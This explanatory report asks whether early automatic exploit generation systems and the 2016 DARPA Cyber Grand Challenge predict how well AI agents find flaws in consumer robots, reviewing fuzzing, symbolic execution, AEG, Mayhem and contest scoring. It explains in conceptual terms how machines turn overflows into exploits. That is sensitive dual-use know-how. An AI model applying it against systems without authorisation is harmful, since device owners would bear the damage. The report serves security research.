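# Do the DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge and automatic exploit generation predict how well AI agents find vulnerabilities in consumer robots?

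## What is being compared, and what would count as a prediction?

Automatic exploit generation is a field of computer security that aims to build software that can find a security flaw in a program and produce a working attack on it without human help. Researchers built the first such systems between 2008 and 2016, and in August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, set seven of these machines against one another in the Cyber Grand Challenge. A decade later, security researchers are giving a similar job to AI agents, which are programs built around a language model. Their targets now include consumer robots such as lawnmowers, vacuum cleaners, window cleaners and powered exoskeletons that help the wearer walk.

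DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the agency's official description of the programme, justifies the contest by the growing range of things that depend on the internet, "from household appliances to major military platforms". A robot vacuum cleaner is a networked household appliance, so the 2016 results might tell us something about it. Whether they do depends on what each body of evidence measures and on what we mean by predicting.

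### Flaws and exploits

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a product's design, code or settings that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of flaws, attributes them in *Vulnerability* to software defects, design or configuration decisions, and unexpected interactions between systems. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, adds weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls. A product can therefore be vulnerable even if its code contains no errors.

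An exploit is an input or action that uses a vulnerability, showing that it is real. Showing this takes work because a suspicious line of code may be harmless in practice. Geng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities*, explain that the input has to steer the program to the faulty line and the program has to be in the right state when it gets there. In their example, a program uses memory after releasing it, so reaching the faulty line triggers the bug only if the program has already released the memory.

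That example is a memory-corruption flaw, a coding error that lets an input overwrite or read parts of a program's memory it should not reach. A more familiar case is the buffer overflow. Suppose a device reserves memory for a 32-character network name but never checks the length of the name it receives. A longer name spills into neighbouring memory, which may hold important data such as the location of the instruction the program will run next. This can crash the program, leak data or, at worst, let an attacker run their own code. Brooks (2017), in *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques*, counts overflows among the most common exploitable flaws.

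A design flaw is a missing or weak protection in code that otherwise runs as written. For example, if a company ships all its baby monitors with the same password, the login check works correctly, but anyone who learns the password from one monitor can get into all the others. A device also has a design flaw if it has no password check or installs updates without checking who made them.

### Four ways of searching

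Fuzzing means running a program on many altered inputs and watching for crashes. Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, trace the word to 1990, when it meant a program that fed random characters to other programs. A typical modern fuzzer starts from a valid input, alters it, runs the target and records which parts of the code ran. Altered inputs that reach new code become starting points for the next round. If the target is one part of a larger program, someone first has to supply a harness, a small piece of code that feeds test inputs to that part. A component called the "bug oracle" decides whether a run broke a security rule. In early fuzzers it only detected crashes, which requires no understanding of what the program is for. Fuzzing works poorly on code that runs only when the input contains one exact value, because random changes rarely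 produce that value.

Symbolic execution deals with that difficulty by treating the input as an unknown and solving for values that lead to a chosen point in the code. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (Bailey and Nicholas, 2025) gives the example of a function that doubles its input x and does something interesting only if the result is 12. A fuzzer that picked 32-bit numbers at random could need billions of tries. A symbolic execution tool passes the condition 2x = 12 to a solver and gets back x = 6. One drawback is that the number of paths through the program can double at each two-way branch that depends on the input, so thirty branches can give more than a billion paths. The tool also needs a model of everything the program interacts with, such as files, networks and hardware. Many systems therefore combine the two methods, running a fuzzer until it stops reaching new code and then using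 the solver on the branch that blocked it.

A cyber reasoning system is a machine that finds, proves and repairs software flaws by itself. *The Coming Era of AlphaHacking?* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2018) divides this work into detection, exploitation and patching. In a contest, the system submits a proof of vulnerability, an input that shows the flaw is real, and each contest sets its own standard for that proof. DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, accepted an input that made the program behave abnormally, for instance by crashing (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). Systems in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge worked on compiled programs, without the source code, on an operating system that the organisers had made for the event. Systems in the AI Cyber Challenge had the source code of real open-source projects and could use language models.

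In this report, an AI agent is a language model that plans, runs tools, reads the results and continues towards a goal. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that the term has no standard definition. They compare OpenAI's wording, systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. This self-direction is probably the more important property for security testing. A conventional scanner compares a device with a list of known weaknesses, whereas an agent can examine the maker's phone app, form a hypothesis about how the robot checks who is sending it commands, write a short test, and revise the hypothesis if the test fails. Agents can also run conventional tools such as fuzzers, so the two categories overlap, and several finalists in DARPA's second contest built agents into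 their cyber reasoning systems.

### The parts of a connected robot

Suppose the owner of a robot lawnmower taps "start" in the phone app while at work. The app sends the request to the maker's cloud service, a set of servers on the internet, which passes it to the robot over the home's Wi-Fi or, in some models, a mobile-phone link. The robot's onboard computer works out a route from its map and sensors and sends instructions to the motor controllers, much smaller computers that set the power of each motor. *Modeling the power consumption of a Wifibot* (2015) describes this division of labour as common in mobile robots, though in some, one device does both jobs.

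Products vary a good deal around this pattern. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, used an AI agent to test three products that have little hardware in common. The lawnmower carries a Linux computer, a camera, a laser scanner, satellite positioning and a mobile modem. The exoskeleton has a main board and two motor controllers, joined by the kind of internal network that cars use. The window cleaner is built on a single Bluetooth chip and reaches the cloud only through the owner's phone.

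Bluetooth is the usual short-range radio link, and it lets a phone within some tens of metres connect directly to the robot rather than through the cloud. The route through the home network may be reasonably well protected. Ulsmåg, Lin and Lee (2024), in *Investigating the Privacy Risk of Using Robot Vacuum Cleaners in Smart Environments*, found that the iRobot vacuum cleaner they studied encrypted its traffic with the maker's servers. But a tester can't infer from protection on one route whether the other is protected.

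Both links may also carry updates to the robot's firmware, the software stored in a device that runs its hardware. Most modern devices keep firmware in rewritable memory, so the maker can replace it remotely to fix flaws after the sale. An attacker can use the same channel to install their own firmware if the robot does not check where updates come from.

Some robots, including the lawnmower, also use ROS 2, the successor to the Robot Operating System (ROS). Despite its name, ROS 2 is a set of software that runs on top of an ordinary operating system and lets a robot's components exchange messages. Components such as the camera driver, the map and the route planner run separately. A component publishes messages on a named topic, and every component that subscribes to the topic receives them. *Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) states that the original ROS had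 no built-in security. ROS 2 offers authentication, encryption and access control, but each robot's designers decide how to configure them, so knowing that a product uses ROS 2 isn't enough to tell whether its messages are protected.

### The quantities to compare

The obvious measure to compare is the share of flaws found, but calculating it requires a known total. Contest organisers know how many flaws they planted. The scored part of the AI Cyber Challenge final contained 63 planted flaws in 48 software projects, so a system that found 21 would have found a third of them, though real projects may also contain other flaws. Nobody knows the total for a robot lawnmower sold to consumers. If an agent finds 21 flaws in one, there may have been 22 or 500. Tests on robots therefore produce counts, and a count can be high because the agent is good at finding flaws or because the product has many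 of them.

A drawback of planting flaws is that they may be unlike accidental ones. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers on programs with planted flaws and concluded that the planted flaws were significantly easier to find than natural ones. Automatic tools made most of the planted flaws. Security experts wrote the Cyber Grand Challenge flaws by hand, and Geng and colleagues judged them more realistic in some respects than machine-made ones, though still different from those in real software.

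Time to exploit ends with a working exploit or a first attack, but its starting point must be stated, because the clock may start when a machine receives a program, when someone publishes a flaw, when the maker releases a fix or when a tester opens the box. When DARPA (2016) announced the winners of the Cyber Grand Challenge, it contrasted machines that had to find and patch flaws "within seconds" with "the usual months". The seconds are time spent working on software the machine has been given, whereas the months come from estimates of how long a flaw survives before someone finds and repairs it, including all the time when nobody was looking. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the clock started when the organisers sent out a task, and a last-minute answer earned half the points of an immediate one. For their robots, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give approximate hours of active analysis, which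 they say are not controlled measurements. The computing budget also matters, because a hundred machines can shorten a search without any improvement in the method. Each finalist in the AI Cyber Challenge had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language-model use.

Flaws can be roughly divided into memory corruption and design flaws, but some fit neither kind. The AI Cyber Challenge, for example, also included command injection, a coding error that makes a program run part of its input as a command but corrupts no memory. The division is still useful because the two kinds differ in how a machine can recognise them. Memory corruption often causes a crash, whereas a robot that obeys a stranger's phone keeps working normally, and the tester must know whom it should obey to notice the flaw. Manès and colleagues note that a bug oracle can check any rule if breaking it has an observable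 effect during a run, so the difficulty is in stating the rule.

Human help is harder to measure. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in an earlier essay also titled *Cybersecurity AI*, proposes a scale modelled on the one for self-driving cars. At Level 0 a person works without tools, and at Level 1 a person uses tools but makes every decision. At Level 2 the software suggests a plan that a person carries out. At Level 3 it completes whole attacks in well-defined situations, at Level 4 it also proposes countermeasures, under supervision, and at Level 5 it works without any human involvement. He places CAI, his own group's agent, near Level 4. In the later robot tests that used CAI, a human operator guided the work and stepped in for safety.

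The contest machines ran without human help during the event, but the organisers had already chosen the programs and set the rule for success. In the second contest, they also left five projects out of the scoring because these had no harness. A fair comparison has to count human help given before and after a run as well as during it.

The last quantity is the ability to repair flaws. A good patch removes the flaw and leaves the program working, and both DARPA contests tested for this. In the second contest, a patch earned three to six points and a proof of vulnerability only one or two, because a patch saves a developer more work. A patch for a consumer robot must also reach the machines in people's homes, and usually only the maker can send it there.

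### Direction, size and kind

An old result might predict the direction of progress: machines will do more of this work over time, faster and with less human help. DARPA's own forecast was of this kind. Mike Walker, who ran the first contest, spoke of "lighting a spark" and of technology that would follow, but gave no figures. Tests on comparable robots at different dates would confirm the prediction if later systems found more vulnerabilities, or found as many with less help. Level results over several years would count against it, as would gains that came only from adding people. Confirmation would mean little, however, because almost any forecast of better software eventually comes true. Today's agents also rely on language models that did not exist in 2016, so they might have improved just as much if DARPA had never held its contest.

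A prediction of size is much riskier. It is a prediction that a figure from the earlier work, such as the fraction of planted flaws that a machine found or the hours it needed, will be about the same for robots. To test this, someone would have to plant flaws in a robot or otherwise establish how many it has, start the clock at the same event as in the earlier work, and allow the same human help. A result near the old figure would confirm the prediction, and one several times higher or lower would refute it. A count of flaws in a shop-bought robot is not enough on its own to confirm or refute the prediction.

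The third possibility is that the early systems predict which kind of flaw agents find first. Those systems looked mainly for memory corruption. If the pattern carries over, agents should find memory-corruption flaws in robots sooner and more reliably than missing passwords and unsigned updates. The opposite order would refute the prediction, provided that the robots had both kinds of flaw and the agent looked for both. These conditions matter because almost any tester would notice that a robot has no password check, so we learn more about the robot than about the agent when the agent finds that flaw. A cleaner test would use devices with known numbers of both kinds.

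A looser prediction is that automated systems first find the flaws they can confirm without a person. A fuzzer can detect a crash, and an agent might check whether a robot moves when a stranger tells it to. The pattern seen in the early systems could hold for robots even if the flaws are of a different kind. The prediction would fail if agents did equally well on flaws that only human judgement can confirm, such as a maker collecting a map of the owner's garden without good reason.

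## What could the first automatic exploit generators do?

Much of the early work on automatic exploit generation came from David Brumley's group at Carnegie Mellon University. The group's first system started from the patch that fixed a flaw, so it did not have to find the flaw itself.

### Working backwards from a patch

When a company releases a patch, anyone can compare the old program with the new one and see what changed. Security companies were already doing this by hand. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated part of the work. They observed that many flaws exist because a program accepts inputs it should reject, and that programmers usually fix such a flaw by adding a check. An input that fails the new check will therefore probably trigger the flaw in the old version.

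The paper's running example is a program that reads a whole number, adds 2 if it is even or 3 if it is odd, and reserves that many bytes of memory. The computer stores the number in 32 bits, so a sum above about 4.3 billion wraps round to almost zero, like a car's mileage counter. The program then reserves far too little memory. The patch adds a check that the sum is larger than the original number. Only the three largest of the 4.3 billion possible inputs fail this check, so a solver is far more likely than random testing to find one.

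The system used an existing tool to compare the two compiled programs and list the new checks. For each check, it built a formula describing the inputs that would reach the check and fail it, and passed the formula to a solver. It then ran the old program on any input the solver found, while a monitor watched for a broken safety rule. The hard part was deciding which paths through the program the formula should cover. A formula covering one recorded run was quick to solve, but the new check might be impossible to fail on that path, and a formula covering every path could exhaust the solver's memory. For two flaws, the system succeeded only by combining the two methods, following a recorded run as far as the changed procedure and then considering all the paths from there.

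Brumley and colleagues tried this on five flaws that Microsoft had patched, and got an exploit for each. They knew of no public exploit for three of the five. The fastest method for each flaw took between 28 seconds and a little over six minutes, including the time to compare the two versions. These times cover only the check that mattered, on the assumption that an attacker could try all the checks at once on separate machines. They also leave out the researchers' work in supplying the recorded runs, which in one case meant making a suitable picture in PowerPoint.

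Three of the five flaws involved memory corruption. The fourth let outsiders read files that a web server should have hidden, and the fifth could send Windows' networking code into an endless loop and freeze the machine. The system could produce inputs for these last two because the patches showed what Microsoft's programmers wanted to block. It had no monitor that could recognise either effect, so the researchers confirmed both by hand.

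Errata Security, in *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), objected that the paper's exploits were not "working exploits". The company, which worked out exploits from patches a couple of times a month, divided the job into five steps: find what changed, find values that trigger the changed code, find a file or network message that carries those values there, turn the fault into control of the machine, and adapt the result to different versions of the target. It said the paper automated only the second step, which in its experience took the least time.

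Brumley and colleagues acknowledge that they use the word "exploit" in an unusual sense. They define it as any input that breaks a stated safety rule, whatever an attacker might gain from it, and all five results meet that definition. If the patched code is a library (a collection of routines for other programs to call), the input may be only a set of values passed to one routine. An attacker would still have to get those values in from outside, which Errata Security found to be the hardest step. But the company understated the results. The generated inputs crashed Internet Explorer, froze a machine and read protected files, and the researchers also took control through the three memory-corruption flaws by launching attacks repeatedly. A more serious reservation is that Microsoft had already found and fixed every flaw before the system started.

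### Two conditions and a smaller search

Three years later, the group no longer needed a patch. In *AEG* (2011), Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues presented a system that searched an ordinary program for a flaw and then wrote the exploit. They also set a stricter requirement for the exploit, which had to open a shell, a command prompt from which an attacker can run anything the attacked program has permission to run.

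The paper defines an exploit as an input x that makes two conditions true at once:

bug(x) ∧ exploit(x) = true

The symbol ∧ means "and". The bug condition holds if x makes the program break a safety rule, for instance by writing past the end of a buffer. The exploit condition holds if the attacker's instructions are then intact in memory and the program jumps to them. An input can meet the first condition but not the second. In the paper's example, a program copies 12 bytes into a space declared as 10 bytes. The source code is wrong, but a modern compiler would round the space up to 16 bytes, so the extra two bytes do no harm. AEG therefore needed the compiled program as well as the source code it used for the search.

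Avgerinos and colleagues illustrate the process with a Linux tool for configuring wireless connections, about 3,400 lines long. The tool has the same kind of overflow as the device with the 32-character network name described earlier. AEG explores the source code, treating the name as an unknown, until it reaches the copying step and finds that a name of more than 32 characters would overflow the space. It solves for one such name and runs the compiled tool on it to see how the memory is laid out. Then it adds the exploit condition and uses the solver to find a name that satisfies all the conditions. If there is no such name, AEG looks for another flaw. Otherwise, it runs the tool on the name it found and checks that a shell opens. The whole process took 1.5 seconds, or half a second when AEG considered only names of a fixed length.

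That restriction on length made the search manageable. A program might have ten two-way branches that depend on the input, and a loop that copies the input one character at a time, up to 100 times. Plain symbolic execution treats each possible length as a separate case, so it may have to follow 2¹⁰ × 100 = 102,400 paths. If the search considers only inputs of the full length, the loop becomes a single case and 1,024 paths remain. This excludes few overflow exploits, because an overflow needs a long input anyway. AEG chose the length automatically by finding the largest fixed buffer in the program and adding at least 10%. A user could narrow the search further by specifying how the input begins, such as the marker that opens every PNG picture, or by supplying a whole sample input. Each restriction can also exclude real exploits. For example, a search confined to inputs that begin correctly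 will miss any flaw that only a malformed beginning triggers.

AEG also gave priority to paths on which it had already found a harmless mistake, because a programmer who has misjudged the size of a buffer once may do so again a few lines later. In two of the test programs, this led it to an exploitable flaw.

### Sixteen exploits

The team reported 16 working exploits in 14 open-source programs, including two for previously unreported flaws. The paper calls AEG "fully automatic", which is more accurate for the ten exploits where the user only had to compile the program. For the other six, the researchers had to give AEG information about the input, such as that a mail program's input contained an @ sign.

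The results table lists only successes, which took from 1.2 seconds to 21 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer. The median was about 17 seconds. The mean was just under two minutes, mostly because of one slow program. In a separate comparison, the researchers stopped each attempt after 10,000 seconds, and some searches had found nothing by then. Restricting the input length almost tripled the number of exploitable flaws that AEG found within that time.

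Avgerinos and colleagues chose their 14 programs from public lists of known flaws. Their table includes only programs that AEG exploited, and they don't say how many others they tried, so we can't calculate a success rate. The two new flaws are better evidence that AEG could search, though both were in programs already listed for another overflow. An attacker could use them only by controlling settings on the victim's own computer, and the researchers concede that most such attacks are "not terribly exciting".

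Only two of the 16 exploits worked over a network. Fourteen of the 16 used overflows on the stack, the region of memory that holds a program's return addresses, and the rest used format-string flaws, in which a program treats a user's text as formatting instructions. AEG did not handle overflows elsewhere in memory, and the researchers did not try to defeat two common defences. One places parts of a program at unpredictable addresses, and the other stops the computer from running instructions stored in writable memory. AEG would not have detected a missing password check, because that flaw breaks none of the memory rules in its bug condition.

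The paper nevertheless states that practical AEG "fundamentally changes the perceived capabilities of attackers". Sean Heelan, who had built a similar system for his master's degree in 2009, was scathing about this claim at the time. He called the flaws "fuzzable fruit" and wrote that he had seen complete beginners produce exploits of the same quality after a couple of days' teaching. Heelan later argued in *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters* that every system up to and including those in the Cyber Grand Challenge was wrong to try to turn a crashing input into an exploit in a single step, whereas a human expert usually treats the crash as a starting point and builds the attack in stages.

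He is right that 16 exploits for mostly small, undefended programs don't support a claim about attackers in general. But he concedes that the one-step method works on targets with few protections, such as "IoT junk", meaning cheap internet-connected devices. Some consumer robots may belong in that category. If so, his criticism applies less to them than to a web browser.

### Mayhem without the source code

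The group's next system, Mayhem, needed only the compiled program. *Automatic Exploit Generation*, a 2014 article by the same group, describes a small test that, unlike the AEG results, counted the exploitable flaws the system missed. In June 2012 the researchers ran a crude fuzzer for 13 minutes on 1,168 programs from Debian, a free version of Linux, and found 52 distinct bugs. They checked the bugs by hand and judged that five would let an attacker take control. Mayhem produced exploits for four of the five, taking between half a second and 28 seconds. On the fifth, the solver got stuck on a condition that turned out to be unnecessary, and after the researchers removed it, Mayhem finished in under five seconds.

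Four out of five is the closest thing to a success rate from this period. It covers only exploitation, since the fuzzer had already found the bugs, and five is a very small sample. The article calls the problem "far from being solved". Mayhem usually could not reach flaws deep inside large programs such as Internet Explorer, or flaws that appear only after a user has logged in and exchanged several messages with the program.

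People had also done a great deal of work before any of these runs began. A symbolic execution tool needs an exact description of what each processor instruction does, and the group spent almost a year removing errors from its description of one family of instructions. For AEG, the researchers also wrote stand-ins for about 70 operating-system functions. An AI agent can now do some of this preparation. In *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026), an agent built the environment that the code under test needed. The symbolic execution tool found 212 bugs, 110 of them in functions that could not have run without that environment.

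### The Debian survey

In *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, Brumley (2018) describes a much larger run before the contest, in which Mayhem examined 37,391 programs, "every Debian program available", and found 13,875 new bugs. Mayhem turned 250 of those bugs into exploits that opened a shell. Brumley puts the cost at 28 cents a bug and $21 an exploit.

About 1.8% of the bugs (250 of 13,875) led to such an exploit. A bug here is any mistake that made a program crash, and most crashes give an attacker nothing. In *1.2k bug reports for Debian, some may be security* (2013), Alexandre Rebert, a member of the team, confirmed that most of the bugs from an earlier run on some 23,000 programs had no security implications. ForAllSecure, the company that Brumley co-founded to develop Mayhem, has since described the 28 cents as the price of discovering and proving "each new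 vulnerability", which makes the result sound far more impressive than it was. However, the share of bugs that someone could have exploited may be higher than 1.8%, because Mayhem could miss exploitable bugs, as it did in the 2012 test.

Brumley's article also gives inconsistent computing times for the survey, with a total of three years of processor time but only five minutes per program. Three years divided among 37,391 programs is about 42 minutes each, while five minutes each adds up to only about four months. He cites no source for the survey. The closest published original is *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting*, by Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues (2014), who tested 33,248 Debian programs with a related system called MergePoint. They allowed up to 15 minutes a run and gave some programs three runs. They report 18 months of processor time, or about 24 minutes a program, which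 suggests that Brumley's five-minute figure is the mistake. However, one of the paper's tables gives a total running time of about seven and a half years, more than its stated limits would allow.

The prices seem to come from this earlier study too. At 28 cents for each of its 11,687 bugs, the total would be about $3,270, or $21.50 for each of its 152 confirmed exploits. The same calculation with Brumley's totals gives only $15.50. Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues ran the survey on their own cluster of 100 virtual machines and based the 28 cents on what Amazon would have charged. The figure covers computer time but not the researchers' time.

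### How the choice of targets changes the rate

The Debian study avoided the selection problem in the AEG results because the researchers took every program they could extract from Debian's main collection and "did not pick particular binaries". The table compares it with the other tests.

| Test | Where the targets came from | Programs | Bugs | Working exploits | Exploits per 100 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
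| AEG, Avgerinos and colleagues | Lists of known flaws, successes only | 14 | 16 | 16 | 100 |
| Mayhem in 2012, *Automatic Exploit Generation* | One Debian directory, bugs from a simple fuzzer | 1,168 | 52 | 4 | 8 |
| MergePoint, Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues | Debian's main collection | 33,248 | 11,687 | 152 | 1.3 |
| Mayhem, Brumley | "Every Debian program available" | 37,391 | 13,875 | 250 | 1.8 |

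The success rate falls from 100 percent to under 2 percent even though the same group's tools were improving, surely mainly because of how the targets were chosen. The AEG table leaves out failures by design. The simple fuzzer of 2012 gave every program a very long file name, which tends to cause overflows, so a larger share of its bugs were of the kind that Mayhem could exploit. The Debian surveys counted crashes of every sort. A success rate from this period therefore means little without knowing how the programs and bugs were chosen.

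Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues tested too many programs to adapt the test to each one, so they gave them all the same kinds of input: three very short command-line arguments, plus a file and typed input that in most runs were only 24 bytes long. In 9,517 of the 33,248 programs, or 29%, the system never reached a branch that depended on this input. It learned almost nothing about those programs, but they still count in the total. The researchers also treated two crashes as the same bug only if the program had been running the same chain of routines, so one mistake in a shared library could count as several bugs.

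The earlier Debian run also left out network traffic. Rebert listed the inputs that Mayhem considered: files, typed input, command-line arguments and environment settings. Someone who can supply these often already has an account on the computer, and they gain nothing by taking over a program that runs with their own rights. An exploit matters more if the program has special rights or handles input from strangers. The group did find previously unknown flaws in a few media players and network programs, but the survey's totals do not separate these from harmless cases.

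Finding many bugs also created work for people. By 2014 the team had reported 1,043 crashes to Debian, each with an input that reproduced it, and the maintainers had fixed 162. They had fixed 229 by the time a shorter version of *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting* appeared in 2016. Finding the right developer for each bug and disclosing possible vulnerabilities responsibly took most of the researchers' time. Their tools could find bugs and sometimes exploit them, but did not fix them. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, which a new version of Mayhem won in August 2016, the machines also had to write patches.

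## What did the machines find at the Cyber Grand Challenge?

The Cyber Grand Challenge final took place in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Seven machines ran identical copies of a set of network services, looked for flaws in them, patched their own copies and attacked their rivals'. DARPA's archive of the event records 96 rounds over a little more than nine hours. An air gap cut the machines off from their builders, so nobody could restart a failed process or suggest where to look. Davidson, who belonged to the team behind the second-placed machine, Xandra, counts 104 teams at the start in 2014 and 28 in the qualifying event a year later in *A League of Extraordinary Machines* (2017).

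### The targets

Authors wrote the targets for the contest, so no machine could have encountered them before. Each target was a small network service with at least one deliberate flaw. Its author also had to supply an attack that proved the flaw was exploitable, and a generator for thousands of ordinary interactions, which the organisers used to check that a patched version still worked. One service, by Berry, is a game in which a player who defeats a monster may rename it. The program sets aside 32 bytes for the name but never checks its length. Berry considered the overflow simple but the renaming step hard to reach.

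The services ran on DECREE, the contest's own operating system. Programs use system calls to request things from an operating system, and a symbolic execution tool has to model each call. DECREE has seven, compared with more than 300 in Linux. They end the program, send data, receive it, wait for it, obtain memory, release it and supply random numbers (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018, *Mechanical Phish*). DECREE also has no files. This small design saved the contestants much of the preparation that AEG had needed. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues belong to Shellphish, a group from the University of California at Santa Barbara whose machine, Mechanical Phish, came third. In an earlier account, *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017), the team wrote that many of its members thought DECREE did more than anything else to make the contest possible with the technology of the time.

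The machines had no source code and were not told what a valid input looked like. But according to *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, an account by GrammaTech, which built Xandra with the University of Virginia, each machine could watch the organisers' test traffic, which soon amounted to thousands of recordings of normal use for each service. These recordings made good starting points for a fuzzer. Some failed on replay because the service issued a new random login code each time, so Xandra looked for values that the recorded user had repeated back to the service and swapped in the new ones.

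### What counted as proof

The final required stricter proof of a vulnerability than the qualifier, where an input that crashed the program was enough. Price, Zhivich and colleagues, who designed the scoring, describe two kinds of proof for the final in *House Rules* (2018). A machine could crash a rival's service with agreed values in two of the processor's registers, one of them the instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction. This stood in for running the attacker's own code. Or it could make the service send back four consecutive bytes from a page of memory that the organisers had filled with random data, which stood in for stealing a secret.

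Of Avgerinos and colleagues' two conditions, the qualifier tested only the bug condition. The final added something like the exploit condition, but it required less than AEG did because no machine had to open a shell. A machine could also meet the final's standard by luck. One team's machine sent random guesses at the secret bytes when it had nothing better to try, and once it guessed correctly.

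### The score

For each service in each round, a machine earned

100 × availability × security × evaluation

The availability score ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch broke something or made the service use over 5% more time or memory. The security score was 2 if no rival proved a flaw in the machine's copy that round, and 1 if any did. The evaluation score was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals that the machine successfully attacked. A perfect round on one service was worth 400 points. A machine that neither patched the service nor attacked rivals' copies got 200, or 100 if a rival exploited it.

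Installing a patch took the service offline for one round, and the service scored zero in that round. If a rival was exploiting the service every round, a perfect patch lost 100 points at first and then earned an extra 100 in each later round, so it soon made up the loss. If nobody could exploit the service, the same patch lost 200 points and gained nothing. The right choice depended on how many flaws the rivals would find, which no machine could determine in advance.

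### The qualifier

In the qualifier, on 3 June 2015, the machines had 24 hours to work on 131 programs. The security company Trail of Bits found flaws in 65 of them, the second-highest number of any team, but missed the final. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) attributes this to the team's patches, which slowed the programs so much that it came ninth. The team should have come second by its own measurements, but DARPA kept the official measuring tools secret, and they produced a score only a fifth as high as the team had calculated. Shellphish qualified with crashes in 42 programs, using a machine it built in two and a half weeks.

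Trail of Bits found crashes in about 50% of programs and Shellphish in 32%, but the final would not have accepted crashes. People could also watch and restart their machines, provided they used no knowledge of the programs. Trail of Bits rented 297 large servers from Amazon and later worked out that 17 would have been enough, so a shortage of computers does not explain why it found nothing in 66 programs.

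### Twenty services out of 82

In the final, the machines proved flaws in 20 of the 82 challenge sets, each of which was a service made up of one or more programs. In at least five of the 20, they found flaws that the challenge writers had not intended. Most of the flaws were stack overflows, and in the opinion of Chris Eagle of the Naval Postgraduate School, a co-author of *House Rules*, there was only one legitimate exploit of heap corruption. This account comes from Eagle's April 2017 post to a security mailing list, which *DARPA CGC Recap* (Auto, 2017) quotes in full.

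Together, the seven machines exploited 20 of the 82 services, or 24%. A service counted as exploited if a machine proved one flaw in it, even if it contained several, so this figure isn't the share of flaws the machines found. Mechanical Phish exploited the most services, 15, or 18%.

The unintended flaws are perhaps the most interesting result. Price and colleagues found no evidence that any machine exploited a flaw that a rival's patch had accidentally introduced, so the unintended flaws were probably mistakes by the programs' original authors. Bundt and colleagues' objection that planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones doesn't apply to them. But they were in small programs on a very simple operating system.

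One reason stack overflows dominated is that they can overwrite a return address directly, which gets the attacker most of the way to the controlled crash that the rules required. An overflow in the heap, the memory that a program requests as it runs, damages neighbouring data, and whether this helps an attacker depends on what the program has requested and released beforehand. Every service in the final also managed its heap with custom code that the machines had never seen. Schmidt, who wrote a service with a heap flaw, expected it to be "quite challenging for an autonomous system". Galactica, which came fifth overall, nevertheless exploited that service against two rivals in round 73. Eagle doesn't say whether this was the one legitimate case.

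The 24% probably understates how many flawed services the machines detected. Mechanical Phish found crashes that looked exploitable in more than 40 programs but produced only 15 exploits. Team Shellphish traced part of the gap to a stray line of code that stopped the machine from attacking services made up of several programs, and suspected that scheduling faults caused the rest. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues add a more basic reason, which is that their machine tried a fixed list of techniques on each crash and could not go back to arrange the program's memory before triggering the flaw. It therefore depended on the fuzzer having left the memory in a suitable state. Heelan criticised this one-step approach.

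Shellphish estimated that the teams together crashed about 70% of the programs in the qualifier. The drop to 24% in the final must be partly due to the stricter standard of proof, but the final also had fewer machines and less time. Services were added and removed during the day, and the maximum possible score implies that the average service was in play for about 17 rounds, or 100 minutes.

### A machine that did nothing

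fuzyll (2016), a pseudonymous blogger who had a small part in an employer's preparations for the qualifier, used DARPA's raw data to work out what a machine would have scored in the final if it had never patched or attacked anything. For each service in each round, fuzyll gave this imaginary machine 200 points, or 100 if any real machine had exploited the service against anyone. The total was 258,500, enough for third place and a prize of $750,000. The table sets it beside the official scores and the number of services each machine exploited, both from Team Shellphish, and Davidson's rankings for the three parts of the score.

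| Machine | Score | Services exploited | Availability rank | Security rank | Attack rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| *Doing nothing (fuzyll's estimate)* | 258,500 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 15 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
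| Crspy | 236,248 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

fuzyll gives two caveats. The calculation trusts that the organisers scored every round correctly. It also misses any attack that failed only because all the rivals had already patched the flaw, since that attack would have worked on a machine that never patched. Team Shellphish doubt that there were many such attacks, because Mayhem patched only ten programs. They made a harsher estimate of their own, in which a service stayed exploited for good after the first success against anyone. This gave 255,678 points, which is still third.

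fuzyll also assumes perfect availability, and the real machines did not get that even for programs they had not yet touched. Team Shellphish calculated that the measured availability of a new service averaged 98.2% for their own machine and up to 99.85% for the luckiest one. At 98.2%, the do-nothing machine would have scored about 254,000 and come fourth. Third place is therefore not certain, but doing nothing would still have beaten four machines that took two years to develop.

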